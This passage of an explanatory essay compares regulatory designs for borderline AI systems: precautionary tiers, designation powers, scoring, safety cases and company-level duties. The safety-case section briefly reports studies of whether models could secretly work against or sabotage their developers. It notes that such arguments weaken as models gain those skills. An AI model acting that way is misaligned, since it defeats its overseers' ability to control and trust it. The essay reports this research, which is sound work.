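Reviewing borderline systems before deciding how to oversee them can cost less than treating them all the same way. Suppose four of 100 borderline systems are dangerous, each dangerous system would cause 50 million in harm if left alone, and strict oversight costs 1 million per system. Leaving them all alone costs 200 million, and strict oversight of them all costs 100 million. If a short review costs 50,000 per system, catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones, the total falls to about 48 million: 5 million for the reviews, about 23 million for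 strict oversight of the flagged systems, and an average of 20 million in harm from the missed ones. But if each dangerous system could do 5 billion in harm, the missed systems alone would cost an average of 2 billion, and strict oversight of all 100 would be much cheaper.

### Rules and standards

A regulator also has to choose how much to decide in advance. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law's requirements are decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles them before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at "excessive speed", leaves them for a court to decide afterwards.

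Rules cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply, because every driver, lawyer and judge has to work out what "excessive" means. How often the question comes up therefore matters a great deal. If a rule costs 2 million to write and 1,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs 200,000 and 20,000 per case, the rule is cheaper from the 95th case onwards. (These figures are invented.)

The AI Act's compute threshold is a rule, and the "significant risk of harm" in Article 6(3) is a standard. A provider can check the threshold with a calculation, but a capable model just below it falls outside the rule. The standard can take account of anything relevant, but a provider may not learn its system's tier until an authority disagrees with its assessment. Kaplow nevertheless warned against assuming that standards always fit better, because a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like,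 and people who find a standard too expensive to interpret may guess.

Rules also go out of date. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed California's compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although lawmakers meant it to cover a handful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, instead of setting a fixed number. This definition stays current, but it makes a developer's status depend partly on what its competitors release.

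### The strictest applicable tier wins

When a device falls under several classification rules, the EU's medical device law applies the strictest one. Software safety standards and the AI Act's treatment of systems with several purposes work similarly. Nobody has to decide which function is the main one, and a provider can't hide a dangerous function among harmless ones. This approach doesn't help with a system that clearly meets no tier's test.

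The drawback of this rule is that a minor function can determine the duties for a whole product. To avoid those duties, a vendor may drop a function that customers valued, or even leave out a protective one. For example, adding a hazard warning based on machine learning can subject a product to duties that would not otherwise apply.

A chat assistant handles every request with the same weights, so its vendor can't follow the usual suggestion of separating the parts, the way software engineers do when they show that one program can't interfere with another.

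### The stricter tier applies until someone rules it out

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 added safeguards to models that they couldn't show were below a threshold. The AI Act similarly keeps models above its compute threshold in the systemic-risk tier unless the provider can substantiate its objection, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

A rule that keeps a borderline system in the stricter tier until its developer shows it belongs in a lower one puts the burden of proof on the company that has the model, the test results and the money for more tests. A developer gains nothing by testing carelessly, because weak evidence leaves its model in the stricter tier. The rule also restricts harmless models that nobody can yet distinguish from dangerous ones, and once the available tests are saturated, that could be nearly every new model.

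A company can't prove that an ability is absent, so a temporary tier can become permanent. The best remedy is to specify in advance what evidence would be enough to end it, and to set a review date. The AI Act lets the provider of a model that the Commission has designated request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Even with these limits, a temporary tier makes sense mainly for severe harms and for safeguards that work, and few people would want one for a program just because it might count as a CV parser.

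### The regulator designates what the trigger misses

A designation power lets a regulator put a system in a tier even if it does not meet the formal trigger. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, the power covers both models whose providers failed to notify the Commission and models that nobody had recognised.

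Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that the state's governor commissioned, summarises the criteria. They include the model's size, its training data, the cost and energy of training, benchmark results, and reach, for example whether at least 10,000 business users have registered. The Commission can therefore consider a distilled model's test scores, which its training compute would not reveal, and how much damage a widely used model could do.

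Article 7, by contrast, changes the list of high-risk uses for everybody. The European Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of Annex III's eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. The Commission can also add or change conditions for the Article 6(3) filter, according to its draft guidelines. The Parliament and the Council can block such a change. Article 7 is therefore too slow to settle a dispute about one product, but it applies equally to that product's competitors.

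Designation makes a company's duties less predictable, and the regulator has to find the model and defend its decision. In December 2014, a council of US financial regulators designated the insurer MetLife as important to the stability of the financial system. A federal court struck down the designation in March 2016, partly because the council hadn't considered what designation would cost MetLife. Published criteria and written reasons make designation more predictable, but they also give a company more to challenge.

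A regulator's power to apply stricter oversight to models below the threshold can be useful even if the regulator rarely uses it, because a developer that keeps its model just below the threshold can't be sure of avoiding that oversight.

### Duties rise with a score

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds are sharp cutoffs. Suppose a regulator scores systems from 0 to 100, and crossing 50 brings duties that cost 1 million. A one-point mistake can then cost a provider 1 million. If each point instead brought duties costing 10,000, the same mistake would cost 10,000, and there would be much less reason to dispute the score.

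Before a Canadian federal department automates decisions about people or businesses, it completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The score determines which of four impact levels the system falls into, with Level III starting just above 50%. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government revised the directive behind the questionnaire in June 2025 and kept the scoring.

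The Canadian design converts a gradual score into levels, which creates new borderlines, and precautions can move a system across them. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system at 58% then drops from Level III to Level II and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Good documentation and consultation might justify dropping that requirement for decisions about parking permits, but less easily for decisions about whether someone can stay in the country.

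Somebody also has to decide how many points each answer is worth, and a system that poses one serious danger can still get a low total if its other answers are reassuring. A regulator can deal with the second problem by setting a minimum level for certain harms, whatever the total. The weights will remain a matter of judgement, but Canada requires departments to publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can at least see how a department reached its score.

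Some duties, such as encrypting a model's weights, are all-or-nothing. A score works better for adjusting how often a provider tests, how many cases it samples or how senior the person who approves the system must be.

### The developer makes a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. Nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases. The method suits a system that mixes learned and hand-written parts because the argument can cover both parts and how they interact.

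In April 2025, the US company Aurora completed a safety case for driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston and began commercial runs. Despite the safety case, Paccar, which makes the lorries, asked Aurora a few weeks later to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it didn't consider this necessary for safety.

AI companies have tried the method on models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Phuong and colleagues argued that a model can't secretly work against its developer if it lacks the skills to do so. They ran 16 tests and found no worrying level of these skills in the models of the time. This argument stops holding as models gain those skills. Later that year, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR reviewed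 the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed parts of the reasoning.

The strong arguments that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends for the whole industry are designed for borderline systems. While sabotage is only plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rest on what the model can't do. As it becomes harder to argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities, the developer has to add evidence about monitoring, restricted access and the model's behaviour. One argument can also cover several similar models, which reduces the work needed for each one.

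The main danger with a safety case is that the developer assumes from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

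An independent reviewer with the power to reject a developer's safety argument might catch errors in it. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and asks those it uses to publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's executives make the final decision. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group ARI, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. An article in Lawfare discusses one way to fill this gap, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with government supervision and appeals to the courts. Critics expect such a body to be captured by the industry or to stifle it.

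### Duties attach to the company

Regulators could also stop classifying individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. For example, a law could cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. These companies might have to report regularly on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their systems, and to disclose major decisions between reports.

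Under such a law, nobody would have to decide whether OpenAI's dots are a new model or an old one with more tools. The law could also cover dangers that don't belong to any one model. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. The two could be very dangerous together, even though neither may be on its own. A thief who stole a research secret could also do serious damage without stealing a model.

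Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a dangerous ability triggers the duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. A trigger based on spending avoids this because it doesn't depend on what tests find.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against generic company thresholds such as revenue or staff numbers, because some leading AI developers have few employees, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based only on spending on advanced AI largely avoids both problems. But it could still miss small developers, and the report also points out that they can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. CCIA, a technology trade group, makes the same objection to SB 53.

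Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-level rules won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the most advanced, and say they have no very good answer for what those rules would miss. They are more confident about handling developers that might try to evade the rules by splitting their spending among several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, this kind of evasion would be easy to spot.

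*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, supports company-level governance as a foundation but lists three limits. Company-level governance works poorly for models whose weights anyone can download, licensing can protect established companies from competitors, and the duties can turn into box-ticking. The first limit is the most serious for borderline systems, because the company that trained a downloadable model may have no control over what others build with it.

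Existing laws mix the approaches. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that exceed both its revenue and compute thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so they do not cover a small company with a very large model or a rich company with a very efficient one. A law that applied above either threshold would cover both, but it would also impose duties on more harmless developers. Illinois has gone further in the duties it imposes, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

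The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models combines a model-level trigger with duties on the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a model trigger.

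### Which design suits which system

The best choice depends on why the system is hard to classify, how much harm it could do and how many others are like it.

| Borderline system | Most suitable design | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| A product with one high-risk function among several | The strictest tier wins | A way to separate the other functions |
| A model that may be able to help cause a catastrophe | The stricter tier until someone rules it out | Safeguards that work, and a date for looking again |
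| A capable model below the compute threshold | Designation | A regulator able to find and test it |
| One of many public-sector tools with varying stakes | A score | Public weights, and a minimum level for grave harms |
| An unusual machine that mixes learned and hand-written parts | A safety case | An independent reviewer who can refuse it |
| Models and agents that a large developer keeps changing | Duties on the company | Other rules for small developers and downloadable models |

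The bank's regression scorecard needs none of these designs. Many lenders use the same method, so by Kaplow's reasoning the EU should decide once whether the Act covers it and put the answer in writing. A wrong answer would still do harm, but lenders and applicants would know whether the Act applied, and lawmakers could correct the answer for everyone.

A general assistant probably needs a combination of two designs. Putting it in the strictest tier would regulate all its uses because of a few, while company-level duties alone would do little for a job applicant whom a customer's personnel department treats unfairly using the assistant. It makes more sense to give the developer duties for the risks that come with the model, and to give customers duties when they adopt a high-risk use. If an agent starts such a use by itself, most of the burden should fall on the developer, since no customer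 chose the use.

Oversight can also move from one design to another as evidence improves. A developer could apply strict safeguards while it is unsure about a model, then replace some of them once a reviewer accepts its safety case. If the reviewer also approved limits for later changes in advance, the developer could make updates within those limits without a new safety case each time.
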